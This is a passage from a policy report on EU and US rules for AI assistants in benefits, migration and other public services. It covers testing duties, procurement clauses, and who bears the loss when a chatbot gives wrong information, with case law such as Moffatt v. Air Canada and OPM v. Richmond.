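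The original seller must then help. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A seller doesn't have to provide any of it if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many sellers will want to exclude high-risk uses, because a general-purpose product counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently does so. An agency that ignores the exclusion could take on all the provider's duties without any right to the seller's test results.

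### What providers of high-risk systems must do

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the authority will use the system. If a third of a benefit office's applicants write weak German, a provider would struggle to defend test data written entirely in fluent German.

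For systems developed without training a model, these requirements cover only the test data. An integrator that connects someone else's language model to an agency's documents might argue that its system qualifies. That argument may not succeed, because the underlying model was trained, but the integrator would need representative test questions either way.

Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions that include the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to disclose that a system works less well for some groups. The words "when appropriate" weaken the requirement, because a provider could decide that separate figures for non-native speakers are not appropriate, or say that it has none. That position would be hard to reconcile with Article 10 if the assistant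 helps to decide migrants' benefit claims, since a provider cannot examine its system for bias without comparing groups.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and makes the provider declare that level in the instructions. It doesn't specify a level, and a provider could arguably comply by declaring a single average. None of these articles sets a maximum gap in accuracy between groups.

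The provider of a benefits or asylum assistant checks and declares its own compliance. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 regulation that only the biometric systems in Annex III currently need outside assessors. A declaration of conformity is therefore no substitute for the buyer's own acceptance test.

Technical standards should provide more detail, because the Act presumes that a company following an official EU standard complies with the matching requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one such standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Companies have a strong interest in how the standards define representative data or adequate accuracy, and outsiders find the drafting hard to follow. In *Commission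 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman asks the Commission to make the process more open.

### What agencies must do

Under Article 26, an agency that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. The logs would help a claimant who needs to prove what an assistant told a caseworker.

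The agency must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If an assistant searches official guidance, that guidance arguably counts as input data, so an agency that updated its Arabic pages months after its English ones might be in breach.

Article 27 requires a public agency to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before it first uses a high-risk system from Annex III. The assessment must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The agency then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

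The Article 27 assessment resembles the inquiry that South Wales Police failed to make in the *Bridges* case, but the agency can do most of it on paper. Article 27 doesn't require the agency to run tests, and it allows the agency to rely on an assessment the provider has already done. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the official questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and agencies will have to use the final version. Adding a question about error rates by language would make the assessment far more useful.

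Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and may not use one that its provider has not registered. The public can read the entries for benefits systems, but entries for migration and asylum systems are in a closed section for authorities. Providers must also register systems that they exempt under the filter. Under the 2026 regulation, these entries no longer include a summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. A charity can therefore learn that the seller of a benefits translation tool calls it preparatory, but not why.

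The full reasoning must still exist, and regulators can demand it. Bodies that enforce equality law can request it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. Requesting the reasoning may be the most practical way to challenge a doubtful exemption.

The European Commission's *AI Act* justifies the law partly on the grounds that it can be hard to tell whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone applying for a benefit. Article 86 addresses this with a right to explanation. If an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Elena could not use this right because the decision to stop her payments was not based on the assistant's output.

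### The translation exemption

The Commission argues that translation should be exempt because an office must be able to read an application before assessing it, and translating the application does not evaluate whether the applicant qualifies. If every translation tool were high-risk, a small municipality might stop using one and tell people to apply in the national language, or leave them waiting months for a human translator. Providers would have to assemble evidence for dozens of languages and might drop the rarest.

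The objection is that a translation can determine the outcome without evaluating anything. If the software turns "I stopped working in March" into "I started working in March", the caseworker will correctly apply the rules to the wrong facts. Under the Act's recitals, a preparatory task should have a very low impact on the assessment that follows, and the Commission wants the filter interpreted narrowly. Whether translation meets that standard depends on the language. In the *HealMed* experiment, correcting machine translations changed scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu by several points.

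The draft also protects people less in its translation example than in the neighbouring ones. The Commission exempts medical summaries if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports, and summaries of spoken conversations if the caseworker was present and can check them. It attaches no such condition to translations, even though a caseworker who doesn't speak the original language cannot check them. The risk falls entirely on people who applied in a foreign language. American health regulations, by contrast, require a qualified translator to review machine translations of critical text.

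A condition like the one for summaries would answer much of this objection. Before refusing an application, the office could have someone who reads the original language check the passages the refusal depends on. That would cost much less than reviewing every translation, although it would not catch errors that led the office to pay too little.

### Rules for other assistants

The Act's main requirement for assistants outside the high-risk category is disclosure. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear, accessible to disabled people and available from the first interaction. Providers must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add this marking.

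Like New York's disclaimers, this notice mainly helps people who can check the answer elsewhere. The Act doesn't require the notice to be in the user's language, although a notice Elena can't read would hardly be clear to her.

Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people on whom they use it. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

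The Race Equality Directive and EU data protection law still apply to these assistants. An agency can require more than the Act does, for instance by using the EU's model contract clauses for AI.

### Testing with sensitive data

To find out whether an assistant serves ethnic minorities worse, an agency may need to know which users belong to a minority. EU data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin, religion or health without a specific legal basis. The original AI Act created one for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended it to deployers and to all other AI systems, including public information assistants.

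The EU AI Act allows an organisation to use sensitive personal data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The organisation must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends. The Dutch childcare scandal, in which officials used nationality data to search for fraud, is a good reason for such limits.

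Many useful tests do not need the permission in Article 4a, because testers can write the questions themselves. Language is not a specially protected category of data, so an agency can compare logged Spanish and English conversations under the ordinary data protection rules. Article 4a matters more when the agency wants to know whether real users of, say, Roma origin get worse answers than other users who write in the same language.

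On a strict reading, the ban on sharing would prevent an agency that collected ethnic data from passing them to the company that built the assistant or to an independent laboratory. The agency would have to run any comparison between ethnic groups itself and give outsiders only the results.

Article 4a also states that it creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. An agency can no longer argue that the law always forbids using such data to test these systems, but the Act still doesn't require it to do so.

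### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because the standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their regulators, and compliance was costing more than expected.

These points about accuracy and data are fair, because without a standard, a seller cannot know whether a regulator will accept its test set as representative, and cautious companies might withhold good products from public bodies. Legislators argued that the change would not reduce protection. That can be true only of the eventual level of protection, because for 16 months people will face systems that the Act describes as risky, without the safeguards it requires.

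The argument for delay is also much weaker for some duties than for others. An agency doesn't need a technical standard to keep logs, tell applicants that it used AI, or record which groups might be harmed. Legislators could have brought those duties in on time and postponed the rest. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* observes that the Commission offered industry detailed guidance the same week the deadlines moved. The new date is fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators change the law a second time.

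A high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the delay allows more systems to benefit from it, because a product now qualifies if it reaches the market before December 2027 instead of August 2026.

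The extra time applies to the product rather than to each sale. If a company first sells a caseworker assistant in November 2027, an agency could buy an unchanged copy in 2029, and the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to it until August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Suppliers replace their models often, so the answer will determine how many assistants keep the later deadline. An agency can avoid the question by writing the high-risk duties into the contract now.

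### Whether public bodies can be fined

Providers and deployers that breach their main duties face fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its regulators can fine public bodies. A benefits office could therefore face a large fine in one country and none in another for the same breach. The EU's own institutions can be fined up to €750,000 for most breaches.

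The EU AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million for breaching certain duties, including those on monitoring, logs and disclosure, but not the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A member state can set its own penalty for skipping the assessment. If it does not, an agency that skips the assessment might face few consequences.

Fining the seller may have more effect than fining the agency, because a fine on an agency, as with the Dutch tax authority, only transfers money within the public sector. If the same company built both the model and the assistant, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises it, while a national regulator supervises the agency. Elena could complain to the national regulator if the assistant had not disclosed that it was AI, but the Act would not cover a complaint that its Spanish answers were worse. She would have to seek any compensation under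 other laws.

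## American federal rules for buying language models

The American federal government controls its use of language models mainly through instructions to its agencies and the terms of its contracts. The White House budget office, OMB, has issued a memorandum that requires testing, but it may not apply to an information assistant. A second OMB memorandum applies to almost every model an agency buys and requires very little testing. Since October 2026, a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency, has also given agencies the right to run their own tests. These rules do not bind state benefits offices, so they would matter to Elena, who got the wrong deadline in Spanish, only if a federal agency ran the assistant that misled her.

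### M-25-21: which uses an agency must test

The first memorandum, M-25-21, is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB director Russell Vought sent to agencies in April 2025. It requires safeguards for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

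The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact. The last column gives similar tasks that would probably escape:

| Field | Presumed high-impact | Probably outside |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Applying for critical benefits, deciding applications or continued eligibility, detecting fraud, setting penalties | Explaining when to report a pay rise |
| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay, including in asylum and detention cases | Explaining which visa form to use |
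| Health | Diagnosis, treatment, and allocating care under public insurance | Explaining what Medicare covers |
| Translation | Legally binding responses, and interactions that directly inform an agency's decision | Translating a general leaflet |

The presumption also covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a process in one of these fields without meeting that test. An official who concludes that an AI use does not meet the test must put that conclusion in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons.

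A general information assistant can easily fall outside these rules. The officials who stopped Elena's payments never saw the assistant's answer, which was the basis only for her own decision to wait.

The definition can also be read more broadly. It covers actions as well as decisions, and telling someone her deadline could count as an agency action based entirely on the AI's output. Vought also lists misleading answers as a source of risk, even where AI "merely informs" a decision. But that list only describes how risks arise and does not extend the safeguards to more uses. An agency that preferred the narrow reading could easily defend it.

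A chief AI officer can reclassify a use of AI as high-impact at any time, and officials may soon have reason to do so for the America.gov chatbot. The government plans to let people apply for benefits through it in 2027, and the "ability to apply" for critical benefits is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

The American rule on translation is stricter than the European Commission's draft guidelines, which exempt the translation of benefit applications. If a federal agency used AI to translate an applicant's interview and then relied on the result, M-25-21 would presume the use was high-impact.

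The administration argues for limiting the safeguards so that they are proportionate to the risk and do not slow down useful AI. That is reasonable for a chatbot for museum opening hours. But the principal basis test would treat a chatbot for benefit deadlines in much the same way, even though mistakes about deadlines can cause people to lose their income.

### What high-impact status requires

For a high-impact use, M-25-21 requires an agency to follow seven minimum practices:

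1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor performance and harmful effects
4. train the staff who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. let users and the public submit feedback

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

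An agency that cannot see a product's code, model or data must still test it, for example by sending questions to the service and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. The first method is usually safer, because a vendor that holds the test data could tune its product to that data. The memo encourages agencies to check for such tuning.

These practices could reveal a quality gap but are not guaranteed to. The tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", so an agency whose users often write in Spanish would struggle to defend testing only in English. The impact assessment must cover effects on civil rights, and an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must check the assessment for gaps. The agency must also monitor the system for harmful effects, including possible violations of civil rights law. But the memo does not require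 separate accuracy figures for different groups. A careful agency would find that Elena's answers were worse than Ruth's, but a less careful one could miss the difference by reporting only a single average.

Agencies can also avoid some or all of the practices in two ways. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices and let people opt out where possible. Britain's equality duty, by contrast, applies during pilots too.

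Elena could not sue an agency for breaching the memo, because the memo creates no rights for the public. Title VI also doesn't cover services that the federal government runs itself, so the agency's own monitoring may be one of the few protections its users have.

### M-26-04: what an agency must ask every vendor

OMB issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI, on the same day as M-25-21. It encourages agencies to choose American products and to consider requiring vendors to update their disclosures when they add new AI features to a model under contract.

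President Trump added a political requirement in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB told agencies how to apply the order in M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December. The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy:

- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty.
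- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model does not slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

M-26-04 applies however an agency uses the model, so an information assistant cannot escape it as it can escape M-25-21. The main exceptions are national security systems and models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence. Before buying, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

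- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Only the model card is likely to contain evidence of a quality gap between English and Spanish, and it may well contain none. The card might include scores in Spanish, but it describes the model before an integrator connects it to an agency's documents. If those documents are all in English, or the Spanish ones are out of date, the finished assistant could do much worse in Spanish than the card suggests. An agency that buys through a reseller or integrator may also get less information, because the developer has to be willing to supply it.

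User reports are a poor substitute for tests. Vought accepts a general inbox as a reporting mechanism, but the Home Office's inbox for asylum summaries received very few reports. Elena could not have reported her answer in time, because she did not know it was wrong.

### The optional tier

An agency may ask for more if it needs assurance that a model follows the principles, and a footnote suggests that this may be necessary for models the public uses. The optional items include the vendor's instructions to the model, the results of its bias tests, its accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, any changes a reseller or integrator made, and features that make the model cite its sources. Vought adds that in some cases benchmarks "to compare performance across multiple languages will be necessary".

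That sentence is the closest either memo comes to requiring evidence about a quality gap. It doesn't specify the cases, but a benefits assistant that accepts questions in Spanish would be an obvious example. A vendor might object that extra requests must be directly relevant to the two principles. The agency could answer that truth-seeking covers factual questions in any language, and that stating a false deadline is untruthful regardless of any political bias in the model.

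Comparing languages could expose the problem with Elena's answers, but it would not help Minh, who asked in halting English. To help him, the agency would have to ask for results on differently worded versions of the same English question. The memo never mentions asking for these.

An agency can also use these disclosures to choose between bids if the solicitation says so. It could award points for a small gap between languages, which might influence vendors more than a request for paperwork.

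Agencies should also describe the transparency requirements as "material" to payment. This helps an agency end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the wording could also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses plus penalties. The risk would give vendors a strong reason to keep their promises, but not to provide equal quality if they never promised it.

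M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Terms already in a contract would normally remain in force, but agencies would no longer have to include them in new contracts. The memo gives no expiry date for the executive order, so a later administration might have to revoke the order separately.

### The GSA clause and its drafts

On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it meant to include in all its contracts for AI capabilities. The draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Vendors had two weeks to comment. After they asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out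 of its next contract update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

GSA's second draft, issued on 17 June, was narrowed to language models that process government data, but its duties were extended through the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that these duties would reach developers who have no direct contract with the government. GSA also made concessions to vendors. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protection for trade secrets, a limit on the cost of removing a system, and a chance to fix problems before termination.

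Many vendors still objected. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed some of the changes but called the supply-chain duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia argued that obligations should attach to the data, regardless of who built the model. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA released the final wording at the end of September and accepted much of Nvidia's point. It issued the clause as a *class deviation*, which lets the agency change its purchasing rules before completing formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October. They can also add it to existing contracts.

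GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases of chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that many agencies use. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the clause as a deviation with formal rulemaking to come, so GSA could change the wording again after another round of public comment.

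### Accuracy, testing and suspension

The final clause requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy when it answers factual questions. It sets no minimum accuracy, so if an assistant were right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Spanish, the contractor could still argue that its efforts had been reasonable.

The government's right to test is more useful to a buyer. The government can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Zava reports that it can test the system as deployed and configured for its users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the testing tools. An agency can therefore test the model together with its own documents, instructions and filters. This would also solve the problem that GSA's USAi platform lets agencies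 try only the model.

Of the three documents, this clause gives an agency the best chance of finding a quality gap. The agency could send the assistant the same questions in Ruth's fluent English, Minh's halting English and Elena's Spanish, then compare the answers. It has no duty to do this, though, and the clause supplies neither the questions nor the correct answers. Software can send thousands of questions overnight, but a program that marks the answers may miss an omission, such as the payslips in Minh's case, or judge Spanish less reliably than English.

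The government may also suspend the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problem. Switching off a faulty Spanish service would protect people from bad answers, but unless the agency had bilingual staff ready, Elena would get no answer while Ruth kept the service.

### Notice of changes

A contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. The government may therefore hear about the change only after users have received worse answers. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found.

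A contractor that tracks only average accuracy could miss a growing gap between languages. Suppose four fifths of an assistant's questions are in English and one fifth in Spanish. An update raises accuracy from 90% to 94% in English but lowers it from 86% to 80% in Spanish. Overall accuracy rises from 89.2% to 91.2%, so the contractor might send no notice, even though the gap has grown from 4 points to 14.

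The clause has a separate rule for replacing a model. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is enough time for a useful comparison if the agency already has a test set. With 200 questions in each language, the agency would have about a four in five chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy. At five minutes an answer, one person could mark all 400 answers in about a week.

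The agency may get less time if another company controls the model. In that case the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which announced on 30 September that it would retire one of its Claude models 61 days later. An integrator could not have changed that date, even if its customer needed more time for testing.

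### Flow-down and the cost of leaving

A *flow-down* term must be passed on by the main contractor to its subcontractors. In the final clause, this applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that hosts the model and receives users' questions would normally be covered. If an integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never sees the data and so has no duties under the clause.

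This makes sense for protecting data but is less helpful for measuring quality. A company that trains a model mostly on English can affect the quality of its Spanish answers without ever handling a question. An agency that chooses an open-weight model should therefore expect the integrator to supply evidence of quality in each language, since the developer may have no obligations to the agency. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause in either case.

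For systems that carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must also provide a summary of recorded actions, including the sources the system retrieved. If an assistant keeps such records, they could show whether Elena's answer came from an outdated Spanish page or from the model's misreading of a correct one. But when the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency without its own copy of the conversations might then be unable to find out whom the assistant had misled.

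If the government terminates a contract because the contractor failed to perform, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. The cap would be US$500,000 on a US$2 million order, but about ten cents on an order at the US$0.42 price that GSA negotiated for xAI's Grok. This makes the risk predictable for vendors, but if a product is very cheap, the agency could have to pay almost all the cost of removing it. The provision covers the cost of shutting a system down and does not compensate people who lost benefits because of the system's answers.

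### What "bias" means

The administration mostly uses "bias" to mean political slant. The stated aim of Executive Order 14319 is reliable answers free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The only example of a bias test in M-26-04 uses pairs of prompts on political topics. The government has a legitimate interest in preventing such slant, because an official chatbot should not campaign for a party. But a politically neutral assistant could still be biased in other ways, for example by giving Spanish speakers the wrong deadline.

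Truth-seeking and neutrality can also conflict. America.gov first used official assessments to answer a question about fraud in the 2020 election, and later refused to answer. The first response fitted truth-seeking better, but someone who regards the subject as partisan might prefer the refusal.

Civil liberties groups want the government to test for bias, but object to the way the clause combines bias with ideology. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that bias is a significant problem in various models. She worries that nobody knows exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, so officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose models give answers they dislike. Her organisation had joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn in a letter criticising the "unbiased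 AI principles" in the June draft.

Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the draft GSA AI clause, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, considers the requirement for unbiased AI technically and contractually unworkable. A vendor can count how often a model gives a wrong deadline, but it would find it much harder to prove that the model contains no ideological judgements.

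GSA removed most of this language from the final clause, but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had worked with commenters to clarify contractors' duties and make the clause more commercially workable. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries called the result a significant improvement with less room for "political weaponization", but warned that an official could still pressure a vendor by stretching the duty to prioritise objectivity. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements, but thought several remaining terms could discourage companies from selling to the government.

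A vendor may answer a request for "bias results" with a report on political bias alone, so an agency that wants to know about Minh and Elena should name the groups and languages it means. The method in M-26-04, which compares a left-wing and a right-wing version of a prompt, would need little change. Testers could compare the answer to Ruth's question about her deadline with the answers to Minh's and Elena's, and check whether all three mention the payslips.

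## Who bears the loss when an assistant gives wrong information

The federal purchasing rules give Elena no way to recover the benefit she lost by relying on a wrong deadline from an assistant. Whether anyone must compensate her depends on the country and, in the United States, on which government ran the assistant. A Canadian airline passenger won a similar complaint, but an American federal agency could probably defeat one.

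### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. The airline refused, although a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

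The ruling came from a small claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as *negligent misrepresentation*, which a claimant must prove in five steps:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made it negligently.
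4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as airline and customer. The airline's own web page showed that the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule there, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other. He therefore found that Air Canada had been negligent and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. On damages, the last element, he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full price.

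The airline offered no evidence of the discounted fare, so Rivers used the C$380 each way that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. With taxes and charges, two such tickets would have cost C$979.48, which made the damages C$650.88.

Air Canada also denied responsibility for what its agents and representatives said, "including a chatbot". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected a similar argument in a 2026 judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had falsely described the clinic's two directors as specialist surgeons. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from the clinic's website, which contained no such claim. The court held that the clinic controlled the chatbot, because the clinic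 had easily reprogrammed it after the complaint. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims but awarded no damages to patients, and it allowed a further appeal.

Elena would find the first of the five steps, establishing a duty of care, the hardest. She is not a customer, and courts are often slower to find a duty when a public body is administering a statute than when a company is selling something. She could answer that the agency invited people to rely on its assistant. She could not rely heavily on *Moffatt*, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow academic lawyers, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

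The case also does not settle whether a disclaimer protects an agency. Air Canada pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers had nothing to interpret. A clear warning in Spanish would make Elena's reliance look less reasonable, while one in English might make little difference. Moffatt also had a screenshot, and without one Elena would depend on the agency's own logs.

### Why a federal agency could refuse to pay

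Charles Richmond, a former navy welder with poor eyesight, received a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he wanted to work overtime, so he asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office told him that he would lose the pension only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay for two years in a row, and gave him an official form with that rule. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned too much in 1986 and lost six months of payments, worth US$3,993. An AI assistant that retrieves an outdated page would make the same mistake as the personnel office.

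Richmond relied on *estoppel*, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has acted on it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim by seven votes to two in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows the government to spend only money that Congress has appropriated. Congress had appropriated the pension fund for benefits "as provided by" the statute, and the statute denied Richmond the benefits he claimed. The majority reasoned that if wrong advice could create a right to payment, officials who disliked a cut in benefits could undo it by misinforming the public.

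Justice Stevens voted against Richmond but called this use of the Constitution a "red herring", because Congress had plainly funded the pensions and the dispute was about how to run them. Justice Marshall, who dissented, thought a court could read the statute to allow an exception. Richmond had asked the right office the right question, and the mistake was entirely the government's.

The ruling applies to money that a statute denies. If the statute lets an agency excuse a late report for good reason, the agency can still excuse Elena's, and its own wrong advice would be a very good reason to do so. A state agency would also have to check its state's law on estoppel, which may differ.

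Elena could instead claim damages, as Moffatt did. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs by its employees, much as they could sue a private employer. But the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* rules out claims arising from misrepresentation, which the Supreme Court reads to include careless statements as well as deliberate ones. A claim like Moffatt's would therefore probably fail against a federal agency.

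A claim that the agency was at fault for not testing the assistant in Spanish would face two problems. Courts look at the substance of a claim, and Richmond's looked to the justices like a misrepresentation claim. The Act also excludes claims over *discretionary functions*, which roughly means choices based on policy, even if officials abused their discretion. An agency could describe its decision to launch after limited testing as such a choice.

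Elena could not sue the responsible officials for negligence either. They are generally immune even when an exception bars a claim against the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. The Act does not make the government liable for its independent contractors' negligence, so someone harmed by it has to sue the contractor.

### Relief for people misled by an employee

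Congress can provide a remedy, as it did in 1989 for people who did not apply for benefits because Social Security staff misinformed them. In an example from the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, a widow asks about benefits at 60, and an employee wrongly tells her she must wait until 62. When she later applies, the agency can treat her application as if she had made it at 60.

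The Social Security Administration's *GN 00204.008 Misinformation* (2023), a manual for staff, requires the misinformation to have come from "one of our employees" in answer to a specific question about eligibility, and excludes general information on the agency's website. A chatbot's answer to the widow would be much more specific than a web page, but it would not come from an employee, so she would probably get no relief under the present wording. An agency that moves enquiries from the phone to a chatbot may therefore also shift losses from wrong answers onto the public, without anyone having decided to do so. Congress could prevent this by extending the statute to automated services.

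The same rule would not help Elena in any case, because her problem was a late report, not a missing application. A separate Social Security regulation is more generous about overpayments. It treats people as blameless if they accepted money because of wrong information from "an official source" within the agency, which then normally waives repayment. That wording could more easily cover a chatbot. The regulation would let Elena keep money she had already received, but would not restart her payments.

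### Germany's restoration claim

In Germany, section 14 of the first book of the Social Code gives everyone, regardless of nationality, a right to advice about their rights and duties under the Code. The *Fachliche Weisungen § 14 SGB I Beratung* (2019), the federal employment agency's (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) instructions to its staff, require this advice to be correct, unambiguous and comprehensive, and add that a leaflet alone is not enough. *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), from the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), also calls for plain language that suits inexperienced people. Minh's answer, which gave the right date but left out the payslips, would not meet these requirements even though everything in it was true.

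When an agency breaches the duty, the social courts can grant a *restoration claim*, which puts a badly advised person where correct advice would have left them. The claimant must show that:

- a social benefits agency breached a duty, such as the duty to advise
- the claimant suffered a direct disadvantage under social law
- the breach caused it
- the agency can remove the disadvantage through a lawful official act
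- the correction does not conflict with the purpose of the law

The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but a claimant who was grossly negligent gets nothing. The claimant can also recover if the mistake was made by another agency involved in the same process. In the American case, the MSPB, the appeals board that first heard Richmond's claim, counted it against him that his bad advice came from the navy rather than the pensions office.

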